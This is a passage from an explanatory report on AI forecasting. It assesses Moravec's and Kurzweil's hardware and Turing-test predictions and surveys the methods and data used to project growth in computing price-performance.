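Moravec wrote that "at the present rate" the hardware would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would have it before 2030. But he gave the present rate as a doubling every 12 months, which leads to 2015 or 2016. A date in the 2020s implies a doubling time of about 15 to 21 months. He may have been cautious, or the 500-MIPS machines may have cost more than $1,000. If they cost $4,000, two more doublings would be needed.

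Kurzweil has given two figures for the computing power a dollar now buys. In *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, he put it at 135 billion calculations a second, adjusted for inflation. At that rate, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, slightly more than Moravec's requirement. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he gives half a trillion per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. With both figures, he claims a 75-quadrillionfold rise since 1939, but only the higher one fits that claim. By either figure, Moravec's hardware arrived in the decade he named, and his $1,000 in 1998 is equivalent to nearly $2,000 today.

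There is some doubt because Kurzweil uses the best price-performance of each period, and a typical buyer gets less. Moravec also counted instructions on a general-purpose computer, while the cheapest calculations today come from chips that do the same operation on many numbers at once. The difference can be large, as with Deep Blue, which was worth 3 million MIPS at chess but only about 1,000 MIPS at anything else. Still, the hardware forecast was very good, because it was made 25 years ahead, required a 200,000-fold improvement and came out roughly right.

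Moravec's forecast is harder to score on conversation because he gave no separate date for it. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction, walking and hand-eye coordination on the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048. If typed conversation counts as social interaction, computers matched humans at part of it more than twenty years early.

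But $1,000 computers had little to do with it, because the machines that pass Turing tests run in data centres, on equipment that costs far more and that many people share. When Moravec ruled out the $20 million computers of his day, he did not consider that one of them might talk to many people and so pay for itself long before such machines became cheap. His prediction about training on large computers and copying the result was much closer to what happened.

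### Kurzweil: the law of accelerating returns

Moravec extended a trend without a theory of why it should continue, apart from his confidence that enough money would produce new technology. Kurzweil (2001) proposed a theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arguing that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy on 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the growth rate itself was rising.

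Kurzweil answered the objection that exponential trends always run out by arguing that when one computing technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. Each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Computing had already moved through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Their S-curves joined to form one continuing exponential. Moore's law describes only the fifth technology, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

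Computing has successfully moved to a new technology four times, which is some evidence that it will do so again, but four cases are few, and the theory gives no reason why the next technology should arrive on time. Nanotubes, the expected successor to silicon transistors, have not replaced them so far. The gains of the 2010s and early 2020s came largely from chips that do many simple calculations in parallel.

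Kurzweil also put the law into equations, which *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book The Singularity Is Near, sets out. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

**V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)**

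This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To get a doubling time that shrinks, Kurzweil adds the resources N that people devote to computing, and assumes that these grow exponentially too. Knowledge then grows in proportion to N times V, and the solution has an exponential inside an exponential:

**N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV, so W grows as exp(k·e^(c₄t)), where k = c₁c₂c₃/c₄**

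The acceleration in the law therefore comes from rising spending. If budgets stop growing, the equations return to a fixed doubling time. This matters for the dispute about what drives AI, because Kurzweil's theory already includes spending as a cause of hardware progress.

The equations also do not specify how hard new ideas are to find. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* considers the more general rule dW/dt = Wᵃ. Growth is exponential when a is 1, but when a is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, which Kurzweil rejects because matter and energy are finite. He does not discuss values below 1, which would apply if each discovery made the next one harder, and would make growth slower than exponential. The theory does not determine a, so we can only tell which case is true from the record of actual computers.

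That record has not accelerated as Kurzweil predicted. The curve he fitted to the twentieth century implies that price-performance should have been doubling every 11 months in 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he gives a doubling time of about 16 months. In the interview of that year, he described his chart as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on such a graph means a constant doubling time, which is the ordinary exponential growth of the simpler equations. His figures from 1939 to 2023 work out to one doubling about every 18 months.

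Even a doubling time of sixteen months may be too fast. Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, but the 2.5-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for graphics chips would give a factor of about 150 over 18 years. The two series measure different things, since Kurzweil takes the best machine of any type. His series can rise sharply when a cheaper type replaces another, even if no single type improves that fast.

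### How Kurzweil reached 2029

Kurzweil's first dates were vague. In The Age of Intelligent Machines (1990) he expected a pass that no reasonable person familiar with the field would question, at some time between 2020 and 2070. Five years later he gave a speech, published as *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), in which he looked back on the history of AI from an imagined 2030. By then he had an estimate for the brain:

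**10¹¹ nerve cells × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second**

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, mostly because they counted different things. Moravec estimated what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a large group of nerve cells, and said his figure was probably too low to simulate the cells themselves. Kurzweil counted the computation done by every connection between cells. With a 12-month doubling time, a 200-fold increase takes between seven and eight years.

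Kurzweil's requirement and hardware date then changed several times, while his date for the machine hardly moved.

| Source | Calculations a second to match a brain | When an affordable computer reaches this | When machines reach human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 speech | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2020 | 2030 |
| 2001 essay and 2002 wager | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2023 | 2029 |
| 2005 book | 10¹⁶ | about 2023 | 2029 |
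| 2024 interview | "about a trillion" (10¹²) | 2029 | 2029 |

The last row is puzzling because a trillion calculations a second is 20,000 times less than Kurzweil's 1995 estimate and, at his own prices, would cost less than $8. He was talking about a chart of computing per dollar, so he probably meant a trillion for each dollar, or 10¹⁵ for $1,000. That is still a tenth of the requirement in his 2005 book. The same book also has a much higher figure. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* allows 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes the important details of every cell and connection, a thousand times more than the 10¹⁶ used for the forecast.

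Hardware is behind schedule whichever of the older figures one uses. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023. By his own count, it bought between 1.35 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁴ at about that time, so his forecast was 20 to 75 times too high. If price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ between 2030 and 2032. His fitted curve predicts about 10¹⁷ for 2026, ten times his figure for 2023.

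The error arose partly because Kurzweil counted in advance on special circuits, possibly analog, that would do the brain's kind of calculation at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary processors. He estimated that a factor of 100 was worth about six years of hardware progress. Graphics chips did bring a similar saving, though with digital circuits, and his recent prices presumably already include it.

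An error of seven to nine years in Kurzweil's hardware forecast would not necessarily delay human-level AI beyond 2029 by the same amount, because that date also depended on software. In *Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020 and that the software would be largely ready by 2029. AI Impacts could find no calculation behind the nine years he allowed for software.

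### Copying the brain or reading the library

Kurzweil described two ways to get the software and found copying the brain the more compelling. Scientists would cut a frozen brain into very thin slices and record every cell, every connection and the chemicals at each junction. Later, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through a brain's capillaries and scan it from inside, using technology he expected to be viable by 2030. Engineers would then work out how each region functions and reproduce those functions in a machine.

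Kurzweil also gave dates for brain scanning. In a 1995 speech, he described a project to scan the whole brain that finishes in 2029, a year ahead of schedule. In his 1999 book, The Age of Spiritual Machines, he predicted that the necessary scanning resolution and speed would arrive between 2020 and 2025, according to *'Human' machines*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor. A timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche gives 2025 as the year computers simulate an entire brain. None of this had happened by 2025. Nobody had recorded all the connections of a human brain, let alone built a talking machine from the recording.

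The other way was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, until they could understand written documents, and then have them read "all of the world's literature" and go on to the web. Kurzweil expected computers to be able to read with understanding in the 2010s, which was only slightly early. His description is close to how language models came about, except that they acquired their command of language by reading this text, not before reading it.

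Kurzweil named the approach that worked but ranked it second. That approach is closer to Turing's child machine than to anything in brain science. The basic idea of neural networks did come from nerve cells, but researchers had it long before anyone could scan a brain in detail.

Kurzweil gives a different account in *The Singularity is Nearer*. He visited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell in 1964 and saw the Perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of artificial cells. It could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or typeface changed. Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, told him that more layers would solve the problem, but had not tried it. Networks with many layers needed more computing and more training examples than researchers could obtain until the mid-2010s. Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a dollar buys rose about 2.8-billion-fold between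 1969 and 2016.

If this account is right, it is a good argument that hardware was necessary, because a promising idea existed for fifty years and became useful once computers were fast enough. It is a much weaker argument that hardware was sufficient, since researchers also had to work out how to train networks with many layers and needed very large collections of text and images. It also replaces the explanation behind Kurzweil's forecast. In 2001 he expected researchers to learn the brain's design by scanning it, but in 2024 he credited an idea that Rosenblatt already had in 1964.

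### Kapor's objections and Kurzweil's replies

Kapor thought no amount of hardware would enable a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, because people learn what they know by living. He explained his side of the bet in an essay. *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002) quotes the essay's main points and answers them one at a time.

Kapor first argued that people have bodies and that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning. Kurzweil agreed, but replied that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and that emotional intelligence would be the main target of work on copying the brain. Kapor also argued that people are conscious and can reflect on themselves. Kurzweil answered that the test measures performance. A machine needs a good working model of itself and of its relations with others, and it can have one whether or not it has any inner experience.

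Kapor also pointed to the failings of expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, and doubted that the mind is "all about the bits and just the bits". Kurzweil accepted the criticism of expert systems. He thought human intelligence consists mainly of recognising patterns, which requires entirely different methods. On the second point, he replied that the nervous system is complicated enough to account for human behaviour on its own.

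The objection Kurzweil found most compelling was that most human experience does not come from books. A judge can ask what it is like to burn a finger or to wait for a friend who doesn't come, and a machine that has only read about such things might reveal that it is not human. Kurzweil answered that machines with bodies would learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them over the web. He conceded that an AI would have to defend an invented life story, which is hard even for people, and concluded that it would need more than human intelligence to pass the Turing test.

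The two men disagreed about the outcome, but both assumed that a machine could not pass by reading alone. The language models in the San Diego and Finnish experiments had no bodies and learned mostly from text, yet they passed. Judges asked about daily life and feelings, but these questions did not expose the models, probably because people have written so much about their bodies, families and moods that a model can learn what they usually say.

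In 1950, Turing wrote that one "need not be too concerned about the legs, eyes, etc." of a learning machine. He cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child but still got an education because she and her teacher found a way to communicate in both directions. Her example doesn't show that a machine could learn without a body, since Keller had a body and a sense of touch. But Turing designed his imitation game to separate physical abilities from intellectual ones, and in short conversations it does.

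Kapor's argument may still hold for long interviews. In two hours, a judge can follow up an answer about a childhood street with twenty more questions. Someone who lived there can draw on memories that nobody ever wrote down, while a machine has to make everything up and keep it consistent. If Kapor wins the bet, it will probably be for a reason like this. Kurzweil's conclusion that a machine must exceed human intelligence to pass already looks too strong, at least for games of five or fifteen minutes, in which a page of instructions and the right slang did much to help machines pass.

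### What a correct date is worth as evidence

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 now looks good. Machines have passed shorter tests since 2025, and forecasters give him at least an even chance of being right about the long one. His forecast, made in 1999, went against expert opinion. In the Science Friday interview, he recalls that experts at a Stanford conference held afterwards agreed that machines would reach human level, but on average thought it would take a hundred years.

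A correct forecast supports a theory to the extent that rival theories made the outcome less likely. Suppose someone who believed hardware sets the pace gave a 40% chance of the first passes coming within five years of 2029, and someone who believed conversation was a century away gave 2%. The passes of 2025 would multiply the odds of the first view relative to the second by twenty. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why people who expected to wait a century should have changed their minds. If a third person believed budgets, text and better training methods set the pace and also gave 40%, the passes would not be evidence for either that view or the hardware view over the other.

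Kurzweil's theory also predicted the intermediate steps, which can help decide. By 2023, $1,000 of hardware had not matched his figure for the brain, and brain scanning had not supplied the software. If both had been necessary, the machines of 2025 could not have existed. At least two errors offset each other. Hardware was more expensive than he expected, but companies spent far more than $1,000, and learning from text proved much quicker than copying a brain. A forecaster has no reason to expect the next pair of errors to offset each other, so the success of his 2029 forecast adds little to the credibility of his 2045 date for the singularity, which he derives from the same kind of curve.

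Kurzweil may still have been right that once computing is cheap and plentiful, researchers will find some way to use it, even if nobody can say beforehand which way. If several routes existed and computing was the main constraint on all of them, we would expect a forecast to survive the failure of its author's favourite route. The story of Rosenblatt's layers supports this reading. The evidence would be stronger if forecasts based on hardware usually succeeded, but they don't. The hardware was sufficient by 2000 on Turing's estimate and by 2005 on Bostrom's lower estimate, and the machine did not follow soon after either date.

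The number of predictions also matters, because when enough forecasters guess different years, one will be close, and people remember that one afterwards. Kurzweil himself recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in the 1960s that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Kurzweil's record is better than a lucky guess, since he committed to a year three decades ahead and has stuck to it, but it is still a single prediction by one forecaster.

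Turing, in contrast to Kurzweil, was more accurate about the method than the date. He described a machine that starts with little built-in knowledge and learns the rest from a teacher, which is roughly what succeeded, but he missed the date by about twenty-five years. If people in 2000 had judged his ideas by his date, they would have rejected the learning machine, which was the best part of the paper. Moravec made the best hardware forecast, with the right price in the right decade. That accuracy doesn't establish that a conversation takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and his figure for the brain may still be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

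## Measuring growth in computing performance and projecting it forward

Moravec and Kurzweil both projected how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy. A forecaster could instead project the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of one chip, the operations it performs per joule, or the speed of the largest supercomputer. These have grown at different rates, so the choice can move a forecast by decades. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) quotes a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated when a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, one of their figures for simulating a brain. They got 2042 by projecting the price of ordinary computers and 2019 by projecting the price of supercomputers.

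The answer is probably in between. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought enough hardware for about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A million dollars bought about 9 × 10¹⁶, roughly a tenth of the target. At the latest growth rate, a million dollars would buy the target performance in about six years, around 2032.

### Which quantity to project

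Until the mid-2000s, most of these quantities rose together. When engineers shrank transistors, more fitted on a chip, and each one switched faster, used less power and cost less to make. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 calculating devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. The median clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, rose from 8 million in the 1980s to 1.8 billion in 2000–2006.

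Then clock speeds stalled. Smaller transistors no longer saved enough power, and faster chips would have overheated. Transistor counts kept rising, so engineers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, shows the result. Epoch AI lists its speed as 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on 32-bit numbers. It has 16,896 small processors, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per step, so its clock speed must be about 2 billion:

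**6.7 × 10¹³ ÷ (16,896 × 2) ≈ 2 × 10⁹ steps a second**

The clock speed of a modern AI chip is hardly higher than that of the median computer twenty years ago. Nearly all the gain in performance comes from doing thousands of calculations at once, which helps only if a program can be split up that way. Language models can be split up because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Someone who projected clock speeds in 2005 would have badly underestimated the hardware available to AI.

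*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured several quantities for 102 chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025.

| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 years |
| Speed per chip, 32-bit numbers | 1.7 years |
| Speed per chip, 64-bit numbers | 2.1 to 3.8 years, depending on the type of chip |
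| Data moved to and from memory per second | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 5.0 years |
| Speed per dollar, 16-bit numbers | 2.0 years |
| Speed per dollar, 32-bit numbers | 2.5 years |

Speed per dollar is the right series for a forecaster who assumes a budget, as Moravec did.

Operations per joule matter more if electricity is the main constraint. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the operations per joule of each year's best chip doubled every 1.6 years for 16-bit numbers. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found slower growth, equivalent to doubling about every two years. For now, buying the chip costs far more than powering it. Nvidia's B300, rated at 1,100 watts, would use about 9,600 kilowatt-hours if run continuously for a year. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs less than $1,000, while the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

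The speed of the largest supercomputer depends on budgets as well as technology. According to Bostrom's figures, it rose about 170-fold between the end of 1997 and 2005, roughly doubling every year. Anyone who projects this trend forward also assumes that the richest buyers will keep building larger machines.

### What counts as an operation

AI programs can often use shorter, less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016. In 2017 it introduced tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers. Each of the first tensor cores did 64 multiply-and-add operations per step, compared with one for an ordinary processor on the chip.

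The rate of progress depends on which operations one counts. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated how long graphics chips would take to become ten times cheaper for the same speed. It found 17 years for 32-bit operations and 10 years for 16-bit ones, but only 5 years for 16-bit multiplications and additions done in a single step. At these rates, performance per dollar doubles every 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years, respectively.

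"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, gives an even faster rate because it changes the operation being measured. It compares a chip that performed 19 trillion operations a second in 2016 with one that performed 20,000 trillion in 2024, a thousandfold gain in eight years. The earlier chip used 16-bit numbers and the later one 4-bit numbers, and the later figure also includes a shortcut that doubles the speed when half the numbers are zero. These changes account for a factor of about eight. Without them, the gain is roughly 130-fold and the doubling time is 1.1 years instead of 0.8. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that gains from using fewer bits cannot continue; only two more halvings are possible from 4 bits.

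Epoch AI adjusts for numerical precision by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that doubles its speed by using numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. This is a fair way to compare hardware, but it understates the gain for a language model that works equally well with shorter numbers.

The speed of Nvidia's top chips on the 64-bit calculations some scientists need peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell, because Nvidia gave the space on the chip to AI arithmetic. A forecast therefore has to use the same kind of operation to measure both the hardware trend and the computing requirement.

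### Fitting a trend

Epoch AI's latest price-performance series shows how to calculate a doubling time from prices. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, it divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them. The series covers 24 chip models and gives the most weight to the ones buyers spent the most on.

The next step is to adjust for inflation by converting all spending into 2025 dollars with the consumer price index. This raises the growth rate from 45% to 49% a year and shortens the doubling time from 1.9 years to 1.7. The choice of adjustment matters more over longer periods. Nordhaus found that by 2006 computing had become about 7 trillion times cheaper than hand calculation relative to general prices, but 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages.

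Taking logarithms then turns exponential growth into a straight line:

**Y = Ae^(βt) becomes ln Y = ln A + βt**

Y is the performance a dollar buys, A is its value at the start, t is the time in years and β is the slope of the line. The usual way to fit the line is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the data points as small as possible. For Epoch AI's series, the slope is about 0.40, so the doubling time is:

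**ln 2 ÷ β = 0.693 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 1.7 years**

From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, which is a doubling every 2.1 years. The fitted line is steeper because most of the growth came late. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Three years of data that include one such switch are a weak basis for a twenty-year forecast.

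Epoch AI gives an error band of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It drew many random samples from its data, fitted a line to each, and took the range that contained 90% of the results. The band measures how precisely the data determine the slope for 2023–2025 and does not include the risk that future growth will be faster or slower.

### How wrong a projection can be

One way to estimate that risk is to check how well such projections have worked before. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested them on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Starting from a date in the past, they forecast later costs using only the previous six years of data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

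A line fitted to past data treats a bad year as a temporary departure, after which costs return to the line. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the effect of a bad year is permanent:

**y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)**

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per year and n is a random shock of typical size K. The next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly:

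**K × √(τ + τ²/m)**

Under the root, the τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. The real errors grew with the length of the forecast much as this formula predicts, but they were larger. Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years each tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. Forecasts more than about a decade ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, though the data for these are thin.

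The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years of data. At that rate a thousandfold fall takes 14 years, but their full formula gives a 95% range from about 9 to about 21 years. That range is wide even though the transistor record is one of the longest and steadiest in the collection, so a forecaster with only a few years of data should expect larger errors.

### Projecting from production instead of time

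In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that costs depend on experience. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

**cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)**

In Wright's law, B is the cost of the first unit and w measures how fast cost falls as cumulative production grows. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, cost falls exponentially at rate wg, so Wright's law and a projection by time give the same forecast.

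In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best. Its lead over a simple exponential trend was small, and Farmer and Lafond describe the two as roughly tied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

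Wright's law and a projection by time give different forecasts when production changes pace. If factories made the same number of chips every year from now on, cumulative production would take longer and longer to double, so Wright's law would predict slower progress, while the projection by time would not change. When production speeds up, as it has for AI chips, Wright's law predicts faster progress. But even a good fit to Wright's law does not prove that production lowers costs, because falling costs also increase sales.

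### The main estimates

Nordhaus compiled the longest series. He set the speed of hand calculation at 1, roughly the speed of adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two in 80 seconds. For early machines he used the time needed for an addition, and for later ones he used tests with a wider mix of tasks. To check that joining these measures had not distorted the result, he had a modern computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Timed directly, it was 470 billion times faster than hand calculation, compared with 410 billion on his index.

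Before the 1940s, the cost of computing hardly fell in this series. It began to fall rapidly around 1944, with large differences between decades:

| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

A forecaster in 1985 who projected the previous decade's growth rate forward would have expected computing performance to increase about ninefold by 1995. The fitted trend for 1985 to 1995 gives an increase of about 1,700-fold. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slow period.

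AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several datasets and concluded that computing per dollar had risen tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, which is equivalent to doubling every 1.2 years. The datasets agreed fairly well on recent decades, but they weren't independent, since two of the four drew on Moravec's figures.

AI Impacts also found a much slower recent trend. In data from about 2011 to 2017, hardware took 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper, a doubling time of 3.0 to 4.8 years. This estimate used 32-bit operations, so it missed most of the gain from AI circuits. Epoch AI's larger sample, also in 32-bit operations, gave a doubling time of 2.5 years for 2006–2021, which Epoch AI noted was considerably faster than most earlier studies had found.

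Progress in computing as a whole does seem to have slowed somewhat. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) took account of new types of chip and of cloud computing, where customers rent time on distant machines. They found that the cost of computing began to fall more slowly only in the mid-2010s.

AI chips have improved faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit operations per dollar grew 41% a year for Nvidia's data-centre chips, compared with 30% in an earlier Epoch AI study of a wider range of hardware. Epoch AI had measured tensor cores and ordinary processors separately, but Del Sozzo and colleagues combined them because a designer can trade chip space between the two. That makes sense for AI, which uses whichever is faster. However, Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find prices for about a third of the chips, and they did not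 adjust for inflation.

Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, still gives 49% growth a year for AI chips since 2023, which matches the doubling time of 1.7 years calculated above. The estimate uses peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, so they look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

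Most of the recent doubling-time estimates that include AI circuits fall between 1.7 and 2.6 years. The estimates cover different chips, years and operations, so the shorter doubling times in the newest data don't necessarily mean that progress has sped up.

### Dating a thousandfold shortfall

Suppose that at the end of 2026 the hardware a forecaster can afford is a thousand times too slow. Closing the gap takes ten doublings:

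| Doubling time | Years needed | Date | Delay if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 2036 | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 years | 15 | 2041 | 5.0 years |
| 2 years | 20 | 2046 | 6.6 years |
| 2.5 years | 25 | 2051 | 8.3 years |

Each of the four doubling times plausibly fits some part of the record, and the dates they give differ by up to 15 years. Lengthening the doubling time from 1.5 to 2.5 years delays the projected date by a decade. With a two-year doubling time, the estimate of the computing required would have to be about 32 times too low to cause the same delay.

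The choice of doubling time matters more when the gap is larger. The four doubling times give dates that span about five years if the hardware is ten times too slow, and 30 years if it is a million times too slow. Uncertainty about the hardware requirement is therefore the greater concern when the gap is small, but uncertainty about the growth rate is just as important when the gap is large.

### Curves that bend upwards or level off

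Exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, is only one possible trend. Farmer and Lafond note that studies covering very long periods find faster growth, which suggests that a constant doubling time is a good approximation only over periods of about 50 years or less. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns assumes faster-than-exponential growth.

The evidence for steady acceleration is weak. A curve fitted to Nordhaus's whole series bends upwards largely because progress was slow before 1944 and fast afterwards. Within the electronic era, the doubling time lengthened for three decades, then shortened sharply, and has since lengthened again in most series.

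Faster-than-exponential curves are also risky to project. Suppose the next doubling takes one year and each one after that takes 5% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about eight years instead of ten, a modest difference. But the same rule produces infinitely many doublings within 20 years, so it must fail at some point.

A leveling off in growth is hard to detect in advance. A single technology often follows an S-curve. In the simplest mathematical version, its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the final limit it has reached. At a tenth of the limit, the rate has fallen by only a tenth. That slowdown would be hard to see in data as noisy as computer prices, even though only a little over three doublings remain before the limit.

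*The real cost of sequencing*, which compares computing with DNA sequencing, explains long exponential trends as a series of overlapping S-curves, as Kurzweil did. It adds that chip companies used Moore's law to plan their research, so the forecast was partly self-fulfilling. But the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, so the trend can continue only if the market grows enough to pay for it.

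### Heat, size and memory

Heat ended the rise in clock speeds and still limits chips. The best Nvidia data-centre chip of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, while the B300 is rated at 1,100, so part of the gain in speed per chip has come from using more power. Data centres can power and cool such chips with special equipment.

Size is another limit, because some parts of a transistor are now only a few dozen atoms across and engineers can't shrink them much further. They have also made chips larger, but Nvidia's had nearly reached the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, so its Blackwell chips join two pieces. This adds computing power without making each transistor cheaper, although smaller pieces are less likely to contain defects.

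Memory is a more immediate problem for language models, because a chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory before it can use them. Stored as 16-bit numbers, Llama-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed in San Diego, takes up about 810 gigabytes. Nvidia's P100, the 2016 chip with which Huang's law begins, can do the arithmetic for one piece of a word in about 0.04 seconds. Reading the numbers at its memory speed of 732 gigabytes a second takes about 1.1 seconds, more than 25 times as long. (The model would need about fifty such chips to fit in memory, which would shorten both times equally.)

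Data centres reduce the problem by processing many users' conversations at once, so each reading of the model from memory serves all of them. But arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory speed. On the trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the number of 16-bit operations a chip can do for each byte it fetches doubles about every two and a half years. They also warn that a shortage of memory chips is raising prices. If memory limits a machine's performance, a forecast based on FLOP per second will be too early.

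Counting operations can also understate growth in computing performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of its hardware research, includes a measure from November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of both increases came from higher chip sales, but the gap between them suggests that newer chips improved in ways that operation counts don't measure.

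### Predictions that the trend would end

The cost of computing has often kept falling at least as fast as before, even when a particular technology slowed as predicted. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom Moore's law is named, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he forecast slower growth. In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computing fell fastest later, between 1985 and 1995.

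Moravec also revised his forecast that affordable hardware would arrive in the 2020s. By 2009, as Grace recounts, he thought that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, until 2029–2039. His original forecast turned out to be roughly right. The revision was worse because he was looking at home computers, while the cheapest computing came from graphics chips.

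Clock speeds stopped rising, and progress in general-purpose computing probably slowed too. Each time, engineers found another way to make AI calculations cheaper, first by putting many processors on one chip, then by using tensor cores and numbers with fewer bits. This record is a reason not to treat a physical limit on one technology as a limit on computing. But engineers may not find another way in time, and some of the recent methods cannot be repeated many times.

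Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they measured will continue, because they expect diminishing returns from shorter numbers and from joining several pieces of silicon into one chip. At Epoch AI's latest rate, a thousandfold gain in price-performance from the end of 2026 would arrive in about 2044. If growth slowed again to the rate that AI Impacts measured in the 2010s, the same gain would arrive between 2056 and 2074.

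## How much computing human-level conversation requires

The dating formula needs a computing requirement as well as a doubling time, and forecasters disagree far more about the requirement. Most have estimated how much computing a human brain does and assumed that a machine will need about as much. A newer method bases the estimate on how well a model must predict human writing before a judge can no longer tell the model's writing from a person's. Now that language models have passed Turing tests, forecasters can compare both methods' estimates with the computing used by a model that passed.

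### Estimates from the brain

Estimates based on the brain vary mainly because researchers disagree about how much of its detail a machine has to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study, as Grace reports it, estimates the computing power needed to simulate a whole brain at the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. The estimates are 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for simulating the signals that nerve cells send each other, 10²² for simulating the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ for including their chemistry as well.

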